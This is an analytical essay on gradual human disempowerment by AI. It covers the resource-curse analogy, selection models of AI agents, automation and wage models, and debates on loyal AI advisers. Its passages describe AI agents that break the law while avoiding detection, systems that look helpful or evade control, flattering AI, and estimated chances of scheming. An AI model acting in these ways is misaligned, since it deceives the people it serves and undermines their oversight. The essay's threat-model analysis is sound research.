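Drago and Laine expect incentives to prevail over ideas in the long run because states compete. They borrow a model from McInnes and colleagues, who rate each possible kind of society by how well its people live and how well it competes with other states. Societies that compete badly do not last, so leaders can only choose among the rest. Bronze once made the best weapons, but it was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could have them, and that elite dominated. Iron was common enough to arm armies of infantry. Power then spread more widely, and economic inequality fell.

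AI could have the effect of bronze if it allowed a state to defend itself with very few people. Suppose a free society scores 8 for how its people live and 10 for strength, and a state needs a strength of 9 to survive. A new technology then makes possible a harsh society that scores 3 for how its people live and 20 for strength. The free society still has a strength of 10, but if its neighbours adopt the harsh model and the strength needed to survive rises to 15, it has to change or it won't survive. An alliance with other free countries might save it. It might also find a use for the technology that leaves its people better off.

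### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine use the term "intelligence curse" for the loss of any incentive to invest in people. They named it after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government that gets most of its income from oil or minerals needs a pipeline, a port and enough guards, but has little financial reason to build schools. Kulveit drew the same comparison for CBS News, saying that oil states tend to be authoritarian because they don't rely on most citizens' taxes and can rule without their votes.

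Oil states differ a great deal, though. Drago and Laine quote figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Each was ruled by an autocrat who had been in power since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people still lived in abject poverty.

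Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's generosity to fear, since a ruler who faces a credible threat of revolt has a reason to build hospitals. Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people from a ruler with advanced AI. Such a ruler could spot a revolt early and put it down with drones, and could close the hospitals once the danger had passed.

They find more hope in Norway, which had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it discovered oil. Its sovereign wealth fund now holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per inhabitant. They also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

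Drago and Laine suggest that people will know the intelligence curse is taking hold when government revenues start to look like those of resource states. Their own figures show that this is a poor warning sign. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's state revenue and mining about a third of the Democratic Republic of Congo's, yet Norway is among the richest countries in the world and the DRC is among the five poorest. Control of the revenue seems to matter at least as much as its source.

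Political scientists also disagree about whether oil helps dictators stay in power. Ross's review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some types of corruption. It also linked petroleum to outbreaks of violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries under certain conditions.

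One objection is that causation may run the other way. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010), a round-up of sceptical research, describes work by Brunnschweiler and Bulte, who argue that conflict and bad institutions make countries dependent on resources. Suppose two countries each export $10 billion of oil. One also exports $90 billion of other goods, so oil makes up 10% of its exports. The other exports only $2.5 billion of other goods because its government has robbed its businesses, so oil makes up 80%. In this example, dependence on oil goes with bad government even though the oil did no harm.

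Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing each country with itself as its dependence on resources changed. They found no sign that oil and minerals undermine democracy. In the published version (2011), they criticise earlier studies for covering short periods and overlooking lasting differences between countries that could explain both the oil and the dictatorship. Levi, an energy specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, recalled the finding when Chevron announced it would explore for oil in Liberia, though he still thought it reasonable to worry about a resource curse there.

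Andersen and Ross replied that Haber and Menaldo's data, which go back to 1800, obscure a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit. Governments in many developing countries then took over their oil industries, and Andersen and Ross argue that oil hindered democracy only after rulers could collect the money. If they are right, AI profits would do the most political damage once governments depended on them.

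Both sides could be right, because oil might help a dictator stay in power without ever bringing down an established democracy. People in democracies today have more reason to fear the second effect, but the evidence that oil brings down democracies is much weaker.

Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil in any case. Oil runs out, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries, and somebody has to pump it and guard it. AI keeps improving and could eventually do the guarding too. But this difference also makes oil states limited evidence about AI. Even the president of Equatorial Guinea needs soldiers who will obey him, so there is no example of how a government behaves when it needs nobody. Oil states also sell to foreigners, most of whom earned their money by working. If every country automated, those customers would disappear, and Drago and Laine have to assume that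 companies, states and rich owners would buy mostly from one another.

### How the three systems could reinforce one another

A determined government could in principle tax the automated companies and look after everyone else, and a determined public could boycott those companies. The fifth claim implies that both become harder when the economy, the state and culture all change together.

In a hypothetical country, a few AI companies have taken over most office work. Wages fall, profits rise, and the government now collects much of its revenue from the companies. When they ask for lighter regulation and mention that a neighbouring country has offered better terms, the finance minister has to listen. A threat to strike would once have worried him almost as much, but workers' taxes no longer fund much of his budget.

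The companies also run the assistants that people use to read the news and write to their representatives. Assistants that seem warm and sensible keep their users, and people who talk to one all day may come to think it natural for AI to teach their children, even if nobody plans any propaganda. The government automates the schools, which pleases many voters and saves money. The companies earn more, teachers lose their wages, and the minister depends on the companies even more.

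A loop like this may or may not run out of control. Suppose people start with 100 points of influence, and a first wave of automation costs them 10. The effects then travel through the state and culture and return to the economy, where they cost people *k* times as much as the previous round did. As long as *k* is below 1, the total loss is

10 ÷ (1 − *k*).

If *k* is 0.5, the process dies away and people lose 20 points in total, but if *k* is 0.9, they lose all 100. Nobody has measured anything like *k*, and people's reactions could lower it. Teachers who lose their jobs may campaign for a tax on AI companies, and parents may come to dislike the automated school. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to believe that the systems reinforce one another, but this reinforcement can still stop well short of total loss.

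### From losing influence to losing everything

Bostrom's party-goers lost their share of influence but stayed rich, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs.

Duvenaud compares people's position to the English aristocracy's before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. He believes they ended up a little poorer in absolute terms. They are a good example of relative disempowerment, but they did not starve, so their case is weak evidence that relative disempowerment leads to absolute disempowerment.

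Kulveit and colleagues count an irrecoverable loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, so permanent relative disempowerment would qualify even if everyone lived to a hundred in great comfort. Some people would find that a strange use of the word "catastrophe". The sixth claim also allows for an outcome that everyone would call a catastrophe, in which people might be unable to keep themselves alive.

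In Duvenaud's account, gradual disempowerment is pleasant at first. Goods and services become cheap, and people may live in luxurious flats for a long time while the machine economy keeps doubling. Eventually something that nobody can make more of, perhaps land or energy, becomes scarce, and people have to compete with machines for it.

A little algebra shows why people's share of income could then matter more than how rich they are. Let total income be *Y*, of which people receive a fraction *f*. Suppose that buyers together always spend a fraction *b* of all income on land, and that the amount of land is fixed at *L*. The price of land is then *bY*/*L*. If people spend everything they have on it, they can afford

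*fY* ÷ (*bY*/*L*) = (*f*/*b*) × *L*.

Total income cancels out, so people could not afford any more land even if everybody's wealth grew a thousandfold. If *b* is 20% and people receive 1% of income, they can afford at most 5% of the land. If their share of income falls to 0.01%, they can afford at most 0.05%. Relative disempowerment could thus become absolute even if nobody's income fell.

But people already own most of the land. They would grow richer as its price rose, and those who did not want to sell could keep it. They would lose the land only if their ownership failed. A 1% yearly tax on the value of a small farm might force the farmer to sell, if the farm's price had risen a thousandfold and the farmer's income had not. The law could also stop protecting the farmer's ownership.

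Duvenaud imagines a small group of humans living on an acre when the same land and energy could run millions of simulated beings that seem morally superior. The rest of society comes to regard the group as "criminally decadent". For this to happen, the institutions that make and enforce the law must have stopped siding with humans, and the cultural part of the argument is supposed to explain why they would. The step to extinction therefore relies heavily on the cultural part, which is the hardest to check.

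The low cost of keeping people alive also makes extinction less likely. If the economy had grown a thousandfold, 0.1% of its output would equal everything the world produces today. Competition would give a country little reason to save that money. If a country that reinvests everything grows by 10% a year, one that gives up 0.1% of its output would grow by about 9.99%, and after a century it would be less than 1% behind. Bostrom's party-goers gave up a hundred times as much growth. The share of land required looks larger, because feeding people with present farming methods takes up a good part of the Earth's surface however large the economy becomes.

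Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't keep collecting a small income forever, and he calls this "one of the fuzzier parts" of the argument. He still puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70 to 80%, which includes outcomes other than extinction. Zvi is more definite in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He thinks humans would be unlikely to survive long once AIs controlled the future and an ever-increasing share of its resources.

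In the online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, one reader thought AI was more likely to concentrate power in a few people, or in misaligned systems, than to disempower everyone in this way. One of the paper's authors replied that serious disempowerment seemed possible even if the reader's assumptions about the world mostly held, and expected the assumption about AI rights to start failing first. The reader still wanted to know how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win an election by pointing out that people were starving while the country built golden statues to its AI gods. The reader asked for a story, even a caricature, in which each step was plausible and power did not end up with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians.

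In 2016, Alexander could not see how a chain of ownership could end with anyone but a human. Giving AI systems the right to own property may be the most likely way around that difficulty, because the chain could then end with an AI system. But legislators or judges would have to grant that right, and they could see what they were doing. Until they grant it, it is easier to explain how a few people might come to own almost everything than how no human would. The difference might be small for everyone else, because Drago and Laine's curse requires only that the owners have no use for them.

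## 2023 to 2026: Models of when people stop being needed

### How a small advantage spreads

Kulveit and colleagues predicted that institutions would need people less and less, but they did not calculate how fast this might happen or what could stop it. Evolutionary theory offers one way to do so, because it describes how a slight advantage spreads through a population. Economics offers another, because wages show how much employers will pay for an hour of a person's work.

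Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, made an evolutionary argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. It starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ (variation), later versions must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness). Things without genes can meet these conditions. Web browsers do, since each release builds on the last, users dropped Internet Explorer for Chrome, and rivals then copied Chrome. Hendrycks expects AI agents to meet them too, because companies will adapt agents to different jobs, build new ones from old ones and copy whatever works best.

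Firms also meet the conditions, and an example with made-up numbers shows what follows. Suppose there are 100 firms of equal size. People run 99 of them and AI runs the other one. Automated business grows faster than human-run business by a fraction *s* a year. After *t* years, the ratio of automated to human-run business is *e<sup>st</sup>*/99, so the two groups are equal after

*t* = ln(99)/*s* ≈ 4.6/*s* years.

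That is 46 years if *s* is 0.1, and 9 years if *s* is 0.5. In the slower case, automated firms have only about 9% of the business after 23 years and might still look like a niche, but they have 99% after 92 years. The human-run firms may have been growing the whole time, like the party-goers in Bostrom's 2004 argument.

A tax on automated firms that cancels their advantage, *s*, stops the process, whatever share they have reached. A tax that cancels only half the advantage doubles the wait, from 46 years to 92. Either tax has to last as long as the advantage does and apply wherever the firms could move. The advantage could also shrink or become negative without a tax, for instance if customers prefer to deal with people.

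### Would competition favour harmful AI?

The example shows only how automation could spread. Hendrycks also argued that competition would favour AI agents with traits he calls selfish, meaning traits that help the agent spread at the expense of others. An agent can be selfish in this sense without ill will, as the lancet liver fluke is. This parasite makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and the fluke reaches its next host. An AI system that takes someone's job and leaves them unemployed is often selfish in this sense too.

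Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options plus illegal ones, so it will tend to earn more. A third company may copy the second agent without knowing why it earns more, so ignorance and greed are enough to spread a harmful trait. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) list an AI race as a source of danger separate from malicious use and rogue AI, and say it could lead to unsafe decisions that are in nobody's interest.

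*Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that Hendrycks drew extreme conclusions without a formal model, although biology and economics are full of suitable ones. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), the philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but points out that dog breeding does too. Breeders decide which dogs have puppies, and they select against aggression, so most dogs are friendly. Companies, customers and regulators likewise decide which AI systems get copied, and few of them want one that deceives its user.

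Boudry also argues that flying has become much safer even though airlines compete fiercely, because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. But he would worry if superintelligent AI systems reproduced and competed without human supervision. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) makes the same exception.

Boudry's reply works well against the prediction that markets will breed AI systems hostile to their owners, but less well against drift. Passengers pay for their own safety, but people who buy hammers do not pay for the welfare of Hammer Co.'s former staff. Tractors are docile, and they still replaced Leontief's horses. If buyers do the selecting, AI will tend to be good for buyers, and other people will benefit only if laws or the buyers' consciences require it.

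### When helping people pays

In November 2026, Lo and Zhao, two researchers at MIT, supplied a formal model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. It begins with Butler's idea that machines will treat people kindly because they need them, and shows that need alone does not guarantee kindness. If helpful AI systems make people richer and people then buy more AI of every kind, unhelpful systems gain as much as helpful ones without the burden of helping, so they spread faster.

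In Lo and Zhao's model, a family of AI systems shares software and infrastructure, so one failure can hit every copy at once. Each copy either spends a fraction *c* of its resources on helping people or uses everything to multiply. A failure occurs in any period with probability *p*. Afterwards, copies recover if people restore them or if the family can restore itself. People try to restore the helpful copies and judge correctly which those are with probability *q*. Helping people therefore works like insurance, because it uses some of a copy's resources in normal times but can get the copy restored after a failure.

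If people offer nothing except this restoration, natural selection favours families in which the share of copies that help people is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q* + *h*)/(2*q* − 1).

Here *h* is the family's capacity to restore itself, divided by people's capacity to restore it. The formula applies when *q* is above one half, and *f* is 0 if the result is negative and 1 if it is above 1. With a failure in 2% of periods and a cost of 10%, it gives these results:

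| People's accuracy (*q*) | AI's capacity to restore itself (*h*) | Share of copies that help people |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0% |

Helpfulness disappears long before AI stops needing people. In the last row, people still provide four times as much restoration as AI does and never make a mistake about whom to help.

Rewards in normal times change the picture. Suppose people also give the copies they judge helpful extra resources, equal to a fraction *B* of what a copy ordinarily earns. Selection then favours families in which every copy helps, provided that

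(2*q* − 1) × *B* ≥ *c*.

With 90% accuracy and the same 10% cost, a reward of 12.5% is enough. Customers who pay for useful services already provide something like this reward. This is a reason for optimism as long as people have money to spend and can tell a useful service from one that only looks useful.

Lo and Zhao describe several ways the arrangement could break down. AI families may invest in restoring themselves. The number of AI systems may grow until people's limited help is spread too thinly to matter. People may also stop checking which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and the benefits go to everyone, as with the filters in Alexander's fish farms. Severe penalties can also backfire when people judge imperfectly, because a system may gain more by looking helpful or evading control than by being helpful.

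Even where some helpfulness survives, it may be too little to prevent the human population from declining. But in the model, if AI cannot restore itself at all, a shrinking human population also weakens AI, which prevents AI from driving the number of people to zero.

Lo and Zhao assume that AI copies that use all their resources to multiply will harm people, so their model can't show that such harm is likely. It also treats AI as a population of families competing over many generations, and they count 25 to 120 of these in each human generation. A handful of companies that design their models deliberately could steer the result more than this suggests. The model is useful for its finding that AI's dependence on people protects them only if they can direct their help to the systems that deserve it.

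### What an hour of work is worth

An AI system can be better than people at everything and still leave them paid work, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose an hour of computing costs $200 and can produce either 100 reports or 4 remote consultations, while a person can do one report or one consultation in an hour. The AI system's reports then cost $2 each and its consultations $50. Nobody will pay a person more than $2 for an hour spent on a report, but a person who gives consultations can earn up to $50 an hour. So it makes sense for people to give the consultations and for computers to write the reports, even though the computers are faster at both.

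Comparative advantage ensures that people have something to do, but the work may still pay too little to live on, as it did for Wiener's men with picks. If the price of computing falls to $20 an hour, the most a person can earn falls to $0.20 for the report and $5 for the consultation. Better software has the same effect. If an hour of computing costs $200 but produces 1,000 reports, a person who spends an hour writing one can again earn at most $0.20.

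The limit can also rise. If a much more valuable use for computers raises their price to $2,000 an hour, a person can charge up to $500 for a consultation. How much people can charge therefore depends heavily on whether computing stays scarce relative to demand.

### An economy that would not miss us

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out where this leads under two assumptions. The first is that we have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with some finite amount of computing. The second is that available computing grows without limit.

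Restrepo then distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which must keep increasing for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which need not. Bottleneck work probably includes producing energy and growing food, while supplementary work might include crafts, hospitality and live performance. He proves that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. If people alone produced energy, for example, their fixed number would limit the rest of the economy, so it would be worth using computers for energy even if they were better suited to another task. Some supplementary work may stay with people because computers are more valuable elsewhere.

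Wages in this economy have a ceiling:

wage ≤ *A* × (computing needed to replace the worker),

where *A* is how much output one more unit of computing produces. Workers who compete directly with AI earn exactly this amount. Those who do supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less, since at a higher wage it would pay to automate them.

The ceiling stays fixed while the economy keeps growing, so the labour share falls towards zero. If *H* is the computing needed to replace all workers and *Q* is all the computing in the economy, the labour share is at most *H*/(*Q* + *H*). This limit is 50% when *Q* equals *H*, and about 1% when *Q* is a hundred times *H*.

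Restrepo's figures give a rough idea of how far away this is. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10<sup>21</sup>. For eight billion people, *H* would be 80,000 to 8 million times as large as *Q*. Computing capacity grew about a thousandfold between 2007 and the 2023 estimate, and at that pace *Q* would take very roughly 25 to 40 years to match *H*. But the brain is a crude guide, because good software might do a person's job with far less computing than a brain uses.

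Workers' pay does not have to fall when their share of income does. Restrepo shows that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If some of them could produce more by cutting themselves off and working in the old way than they earn in the new economy, a competitive economy would already have them working that way. Their new wages must therefore be at least as high as their old ones.

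The proof depends on conditions that may not hold. Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if the people who cut themselves off need land or other finite resources that the AI economy also needs. He starts from an economy without computing, while people today already use computers they might not be able to take with them. In *Discussion*, a commentary on the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that going from today's partial automation to full automation would benefit workers, since wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. The proof also covers only the total, not how it is divided, so some workers could lose heavily even if the group gained.

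In Restrepo's model, people can be well paid without being needed. If labour earns 1% of income, a general strike would reduce output by only about 1%, and employers or a government could easily wait for it to end. "In the AGI world, we would not be missed," he writes. People might earn more than they do today but lose the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues think has protected them.

### The path to full automation

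Restrepo compares two extreme versions of the transition. If there is too little computing power to automate everything that AI could do, firms automate gradually, and workers have time to move to other tasks. If computing power is plentiful and firms are limited by software, they automate each task as soon as somebody works out how, and wages can drop suddenly. The last people to lose their tasks might earn very high pay until then, because everyone else's output depends on them.

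In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh break work into small tasks that differ in complexity and assume that technology can automate ever more complex ones. If automation is slow enough, there is always enough work for people, and wages may rise forever. If the complexity of human tasks has a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can fall earlier if automation outpaces investment, because many workers then compete for the few tasks left to people.

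A simplified calculation shows this race between automation and investment. Suppose buyers divide their spending equally among all tasks, and a machine does any automated task exactly as well as a person. If machines can do a fraction *a* of the tasks and there are *k* machines per worker, a worker's pay is

*w* = [*k*(1 − *a*)/*a*]<sup>*a*</sup>, or 1 if that is higher,

where 1 is what one machine earns once machines can do everything.

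| Tasks that machines can do | Pay with 10 machines per worker | Pay with 100 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.2 | 10.0 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 13.1 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 8.7 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If automation goes from 50% to 80% and nobody builds more machines, pay falls from 3.2 to 2.1. If investors build ten times as many machines in the meantime, pay rises to 13.1, because the tasks left to people have become scarce compared with everything else. But further automation eventually eliminates the gain. Pay reaches its lowest level before machines can do everything, and at that level a person earns no more than a machine.

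*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises a baseline scenario from Korinek and Suh in which automation is complete within 20 years, and wages grow at first but collapse before that point. A nurse whose pay had risen for ten years could not tell from her payslips whether she was in this scenario or one where wages rise forever.

Korinek and Suh also find that the outlook depends on more than the number of remaining tasks. Automating the work that raises productivity, such as research, may benefit both workers and owners. But if scarce resources that nobody can reproduce limit growth, the decline in wages may be worse.

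### Who buys what the machines make?

In the Hammer Co. story, it was unclear how anyone would buy hammers once nobody earned a wage. *Robots Are Us*, a study by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues that first circulated in 2015, addresses this question. It concludes that under some conditions automation can leave everyone worse off in the long run, because people can't afford what the machines could produce.

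Overlapping-generations models follow successive generations instead of treating the population as one person who lives forever. In a simple version, people work and save when they are young, then live on their savings when they are old. Suppose output is 100, the young receive 60 of it in wages, and they save half. The next generation then has 30 to invest in buildings and machines. Now suppose software raises output to 120 but reduces the share paid in wages to 40%. The young earn 48 and save 24. Output has risen by a fifth, but investment has fallen by a fifth, because the extra income went to older owners, who spent it.

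If this continues, capital keeps shrinking and output can eventually fall below where it started. In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff describes this as impoverishing future generations to benefit present ones. In the example, the government could prevent the decline by taxing the owners 12 and giving it to the young, who would again have 60 and save 30. Benzell and colleagues similarly find that careful redistribution can prevent the decline, but that blunt policies such as restricting the supply of labour can make it worse.

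Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes another route to the same result. If most people have no money and the rich already have everything they want, firms cut production and investment, even though they have the technology to produce more than ever.

The decline depends on what owners do with their money. Very rich owners might invest most of it or leave it to their children, so capital need not shrink. Restrepo avoids the problem by assuming that computing will keep growing. Thompson and colleagues criticise this assumption and want future models to explain who would build the computers and why.

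Unlike Critch's production web, the economy in *Robots Are Us* still depends on people saving and spending, and it shrinks when they can't. Owners who notice falling sales would have a selfish reason to support redistribution. They would lose that reason if companies could grow by selling only to one another.

### Work that machines can't do or buyers don't want them to do

In all these models, machines eventually do most or all of the work, but several economists doubt that this will happen soon. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* argues that "weak links" will slow the gains. Desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as those of the 1970s, but their users are not 100 million times as productive. If a job consists of ten one-hour steps and AI does nine of them instantly, a worker can finish ten times as many jobs, but a faster computer can't raise that number while the tenth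 step still takes a person an hour.

Nothing gets finished without the person who does that step, so they are in a strong position. This also gives others a strong incentive to automate the step. Weak links therefore protect people as long as some essential task stays hard to automate. Restrepo assumes that every task can eventually be automated, which rules out permanent protection.

Some work may be valuable because a human does it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where much of the appeal is human struggle and achievement. If buyers always spent 10% of their income on services they would accept only from people, labour's share of income could not fall below 10%, however productive machines became. Restrepo thinks enough computing could overcome most such preferences. He asks whether you would insist on a human therapist if you could have an AI team that knew you perfectly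 and never got tired. Some people surely would, and robot races would not replace the Olympics.

This kind of demand protects people's income better than their influence. If all the musicians and waiters went on strike, rich customers would lose some entertainment and service, but the power stations would keep running. Customers also need money to spend, so wages would depend on how much the owners of computing chose to spend.

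Cost may delay automation for a long time even where it is technically possible. Thompson and colleagues note that annual improvement in microprocessors slowed from 52% around the turn of the century to 4% between 2015 and 2018, though chips for AI have kept improving for longer. They also cite an analysis of visual tasks which found that people would stay cheaper than machines for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Halving every year reduces a cost about a thousandfold in ten years, so machines must now be far more expensive than people for these tasks. A single general system might make automation cheaper than people sooner if thousands of workplaces could share its cost.

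Better algorithms also lower the cost. Between 2014 and 2023, according to Thompson and colleagues, they helped language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have. More efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. So even if chips stopped improving, the computing needed to replace a worker could keep falling, and the ceiling on wages would fall with it.

### The case for slow adoption

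Arvind Narayanan, who leads a research team at Princeton University, thinks the slowest step in the spread of a new technology is reorganising work around it. He made this case in a keynote at the ICML conference in July 2026, reproduced in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He divides the process into four stages: better models, useful products, early adoption and finally adaptation, when companies, workers and laws change. He expects adaptation to take decades and thinks it has hardly begun, even among programmers, who adopted AI early.

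Narayanan's main example is electricity. Factories used to have one big steam engine that drove all the machinery through belts and gears. Owners who replaced it with an electric engine and changed nothing else gained little. It took 40 years to learn that electricity could deliver power wherever it was needed, so factories could be laid out as assembly lines. The change also required different training for workers and new labour laws. He expects firms that treat AI agents as drop-in replacements for employees to be similarly disappointed.

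Narayanan accepts that AI may change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and he limits his claim to a future without a sharp break, such as AI systems that rapidly improve themselves. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any single laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work.

A slow transition would give workers time to learn new skills and governments time to act, but it would not by itself change where the transition ends. Forty years is close to the 46 years that automated firms took to catch up in the selection example, where they grew only slightly faster than the others. A delay that long helps if people use it, but the example suggests they might see little reason to act during the first half.

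Competition could also shorten the delay. The owner of an old factory has to rebuild it and retrain the staff, but a new firm can start with AI agents and never hire the staff. The speed of the economy's change then depends on how fast new firms can take business from old ones, and on whether they can get the customers, permits and capital that old firms already have.

### What economic data can test

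If AI were already doing a large part of people's work at a much lower cost, productivity should be rising fast. American output per hour of work grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Luck compares this with a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that counts equipment as well as labour and removes the effect of using both more intensively. That measure grew by only 0.07%. Growth from working existing staff and machines harder is poor evidence that AI has begun to replace people on a large scale.

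AI can still harm particular groups of workers when productivity growth is weak. Suppose an AI system does for $29 what an employee did for $30. The firm saves a dollar and the economy barely gains, but the employee loses $30 of work. In Restrepo's model, too, wages are most likely to drop after a task is automated if the productivity gain is small.

The labour share is the most direct test of whether an economy still needs people's work, and Kulveit and colleagues put it at about 60% in the United States. But both the hopeful and the alarming models would lead us to expect a high share today, so we can't yet use it to choose between them. In Korinek and Suh's baseline, wages grow before they collapse, and by Restrepo's figures the world has far too little computing power for his ceiling to push the share down soon.

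Employment among young people could give an earlier signal if firms cut back on beginners first, as Drago and Laine expect. But firms also stop hiring beginners in ordinary downturns. To tell the effect of AI from that of a downturn, researchers have to compare young workers in jobs that AI can do with older workers in the same jobs, and with young workers in jobs that AI can't do. If employment falls only among young workers in jobs that AI can do, a general slowdown is a less likely explanation.

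Counts of how many firms use AI are harder to interpret, because a firm that drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has no staff left. Only the second resembles the automated firms in the selection example. The important number in that example is *s*, the difference in growth between firms that have handed their decisions to AI and otherwise similar firms that have kept people in charge. If *s* were zero, adoption could reach 100% without any loss of human relevance. A lasting gap of 10% a year would be a serious warning even if only one firm in a hundred had made the change.

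## 2025 and 2026: Whether obedient AI, ownership and votes would be enough

People whose work nobody needs might still have AI systems that obey them, property that earns an income, and votes. Most critics of Kulveit and colleagues accept that machines could take over nearly all work but doubt that everybody would lose power as a result. Researchers debated much of this in online comments, where they gave rough numbers and sometimes conceded points, so many of their positions are provisional.

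### Loyal advisers

In Critch's production web, automated companies end up using the water and oxygen that their shareholders need. In 2021 Christiano asked him why the AI running such a company wouldn't explain to the board where this was leading. He argued that an AI trying to benefit shareholders could compete as hard as any other and still hand over the proceeds when they asked. Christiano thought that preserving what people value would cost a company very little.

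Critch replied that the board would already have cancelled the meetings. Consulting people slows a company down, so the board tells its AI to act without asking. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this. Christiano answered that a system that keeps its owners happy day to day while drifting from what they want is simply misaligned.

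They were partly using "alignment" differently, since Critch treats it as a matter of degree. He pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. If each decision preserves 99.99% of what the owners want and the losses compound, almost nothing is left after a million decisions. But if the owners meet after every thousand decisions to correct the company's course, they never lose more than about 10%. A small misalignment is therefore much more dangerous without these meetings.

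Carl Shulman, another researcher in that discussion, thought governments would intervene. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China had roughly two fifths of the world economy. They regulate companies for reasons far less serious than extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Leaders with honest AI advisers would learn that they were going to die along with everyone else, and there would be few enough of them to reach an agreement.

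In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that people might not even need to bargain. Shareholders and board members want to keep their power, so they would vote against any arrangement that their advisers expected to take it away. Ordinary selfishness would then keep at least some humans in control.

A defender of the paper answered by imagining two rival teams of people and AI systems. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B does the same but insists that its people stay in charge. Only the stronger team survives. The defender expected that to be Team A, but thought its people would no longer be in power.

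Greenblatt replied that B's AI could compete in exactly the same way and leave only the final use of the winnings to B's people, which would cost almost nothing. This works if the AI is reliably loyal. If it isn't, B has to spend time making it so. Greenblatt supposed that B starts anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, with every position equally likely, and spends one month on safety with a 50% chance of success. B now has to start more than a month ahead to win, so the chance that it wins with its people in charge is

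2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6,

compared with 1/2 if loyalty came free. He regarded the month as a cost that B would pay once. The defender expected safety to go on costing something, partly because it is expensive to establish that a system can be trusted. Three such months would use up the largest lead B could have.

Duvenaud had a different reason for doubt, which was that even perfectly loyal advisers might fail to solve collective action problems like that of Alexander's fish farmers. If several small states in an arms race each had a loyal AI diplomat, the diplomats might make peace. But they might instead compete to issue binding threats first, or a weaker state might refuse a complicated power-sharing deal for fear of eventually losing out. Duvenaud said he was not certain, and that the answer depended on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together.

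Davidson thinks they would be manageable, because the leaders of a few companies and countries would meet the same choice again and again. Suppose two countries each gain 3 a year while both hold back. A country that breaks the agreement gains 5 that year, but then both race and gain 1 a year from then on. If *d* is the weight a country gives to each year compared with the year before, holding back is better when

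3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*), which means *d* ≥ 1/2.

Most governments probably care about next year at least half as much as this one. But the agreement fails if a one-year lead wins the contest permanently, because the other country could never retaliate. It also fails if the countries can't see what each other is doing. Davidson himself describes how that could happen. One country's AI could check the other's only by inspecting its training data and code, and the other country might refuse for fear that the inspector would pass on its secrets.

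People would also need AI that tells them things they don't want to hear. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson tries to make the best case against his own view. In this scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them, and companies stop selling truthful AI because it makes the companies look bad. Companies might even deny this internally, and their own staff would then lose access to honest advice. Davidson found the story more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely. AI has to be truthful where customers can check it, and that truthfulness may carry over to other subjects.

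One reader of the 2025 paper expected developers to be able to prevent serious lying, but still estimated perhaps a 20% chance that AI able to replace people would scheme. The reader also estimated perhaps a 10% chance that it would lie seriously even without scheming. By those estimates, people would lack loyal AI advisers in more than a quarter of cases.

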